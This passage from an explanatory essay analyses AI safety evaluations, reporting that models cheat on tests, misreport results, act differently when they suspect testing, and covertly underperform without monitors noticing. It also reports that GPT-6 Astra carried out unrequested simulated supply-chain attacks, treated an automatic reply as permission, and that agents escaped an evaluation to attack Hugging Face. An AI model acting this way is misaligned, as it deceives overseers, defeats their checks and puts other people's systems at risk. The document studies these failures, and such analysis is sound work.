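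Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of tests, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. It looked "almost unbelievably honest", and peralice at first suspected that the graders were flagging honest runs as cheating. A closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Its convincing account of the work had hidden the fault, as with the programs that misled human judges.

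Other evidence points the opposite way. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models behaved worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrong.

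A model that thinks a test rewards persistence, for example, may ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. This may also explain why peralice's line had an effect, since its mention of behaviour hinted at the purpose of the test. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by always adjusting the score in one direction.

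In 2026, Anthropic reported on a reward-seeking model that looked aligned when no grader was visible. A model that pursues high marks has little reason to misbehave when there are none to gain. Hiding the grader can catch a model that behaves well only under observation, but it would miss a model like this one, so evaluators need to test both with and without visible grading.

### GPT-6 Astra's clean audit and simulated attacks

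GPT-6 Astra's record is spotless by some measures and poor by others. Scale AI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found no violations on the 96 tasks that Astra passed. On a different set of coding tasks, the security company Endor Labs flagged 16 of Astra's runs and cleared all of them, while Claude Opus 5 had 38 confirmed cases of cheating (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*).

Opportunity may explain part of that difference. Astra worked in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace that blocked the easiest routes to the known fixes, and Opus 5 used a different harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 68% of its tasks in Scale AI's audit but only one confirmed case in Endor Labs' tests, where it used the same harness as Astra. A clean record in that setting is weak evidence of what a model would do with more freedom.

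AISI ran Astra and other models through difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people's systems depend on. Nobody had asked for one, and no real system was at risk.

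The two results are compatible because they measure different conduct in different situations. Suppose a company gives Astra 10,000 tasks, of which 20 resemble AISI's exercises and the rest are ordinary coding on which it never misbehaves. At AISI's rate, Astra would carry out about 6 attacks. An auditor who read 96 of the tasks at random would find no misconduct about 95% of the time. Similarly, a high rate of attacks in the exercises doesn't show that Astra cheats on ordinary coding.

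AISI's figure also depends on the test conditions. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally block this activity. In the tests reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more clearly. A customer who sets clear limits might therefore see far fewer attacks, though 1 in 250 is still too many for a company that runs thousands of such tasks. The rate could also be too low. AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), notes that some runs used up their budget early in an attack, so longer runs might have produced more.

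Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and AISI calls this the main limitation of its results. The 29.2% figure overstates the danger if Astra attacked only because it correctly believed that nobody would be harmed, and understates it if Astra held back in some runs because it suspected its conduct was being tested. Even if a model attacks only targets it believes are fake, that offers little protection, because models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

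Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It sometimes treated an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A system bent on concealment would be unlikely to ask openly, so this looks more like overreach than the hidden disloyalty that METR worries about.

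### Evidence that could separate honesty from concealment

A broad improvement in behavior is better evidence of honesty than the disappearance of a few known faults. The first five rows below come from OpenAI's system card, and the last comes from AISI.

| Conduct tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted shortcut outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
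| Working around a warning | 64% | 19% |
| Causing a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misconduct in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI based the planted-shortcut test on a real incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, warned against taking comfort from the fall to zero. Transformer quotes his view that the fall suggests "whack-a-mole" with specific problems, which leaves the underlying drives in place. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes the same argument and notes that the largest improvements came on tests related to the incident. The post understates Astra's progress on Apollo's test by giving Sol's rate of falsifying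 data as 0.36% instead of 36%.

OpenAI says that it did not build training tasks to target the planted-shortcut test. It wrote the warnings test after Astra's training had ended, so the fall from 64% to 19% cannot come from practice on that test. The fall is some evidence of a general improvement, although Astra did worse on AISI's test, which was also new. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an exchange in which an OpenAI employee known as roon agreed that a low rate of cheating is not the same as alignment, but maintained that Astra is "in some real sense" more aligned than Sol. Five of the six rows support that comparison, but Sol is a weak standard to measure Astra against.

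Realistic tests can reduce the effect of evaluation awareness. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with two models, Sol and Astra. Both models continued each task from the same point, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. Sol received 73 flags for serious misconduct and Astra 34, a difference of nearly 4 standard errors. A judge shown pairs of real and simulated Astra runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% if the imitation were perfect. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

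The models' stated awareness therefore does not explain the improvement. However, the monitor relied on written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. Some of the measured improvement could come from misconduct that Astra did not write down.

Souly and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated runs that none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish from real use. A model that can't tell a test from real work can't save its good behaviour for the test, so a clean record in such tests is much stronger evidence. The tests still cover only the situations their designers thought of.

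Evaluators also need to know how much misconduct the monitors would catch. As with the coding audits, the more cases the monitors miss, the weaker a clean record is as evidence. If the system can always evade them, a clean record puts no limit on the true rate of misconduct. Developers can estimate the catch rate by instructing a model to misbehave secretly and counting how often the monitors notice. When OpenAI did this, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. According to the system card, quoted in Transformer, if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The experiments don't show that Astra evades monitors unprompted, but because it can evade them, its clean results are weaker evidence than the same results from a model that is easier to monitor.

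Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company is making its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts, but it also intends to keep other lines of argument alongside them. For further evidence, Karnofsky suggests that researchers could study a model's internal workings, which would probably be harder for it to disguise than its behaviour, and that developers could audit a random sample of its work with extra effort.

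A spotless safety record doesn't show how a system would behave once it has far more power than its testers allowed it. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him and only afterwards learned what they were like. Regulators could expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on ordinary roads, but nobody can safely give an AI system a real chance to take control to see what it would do.
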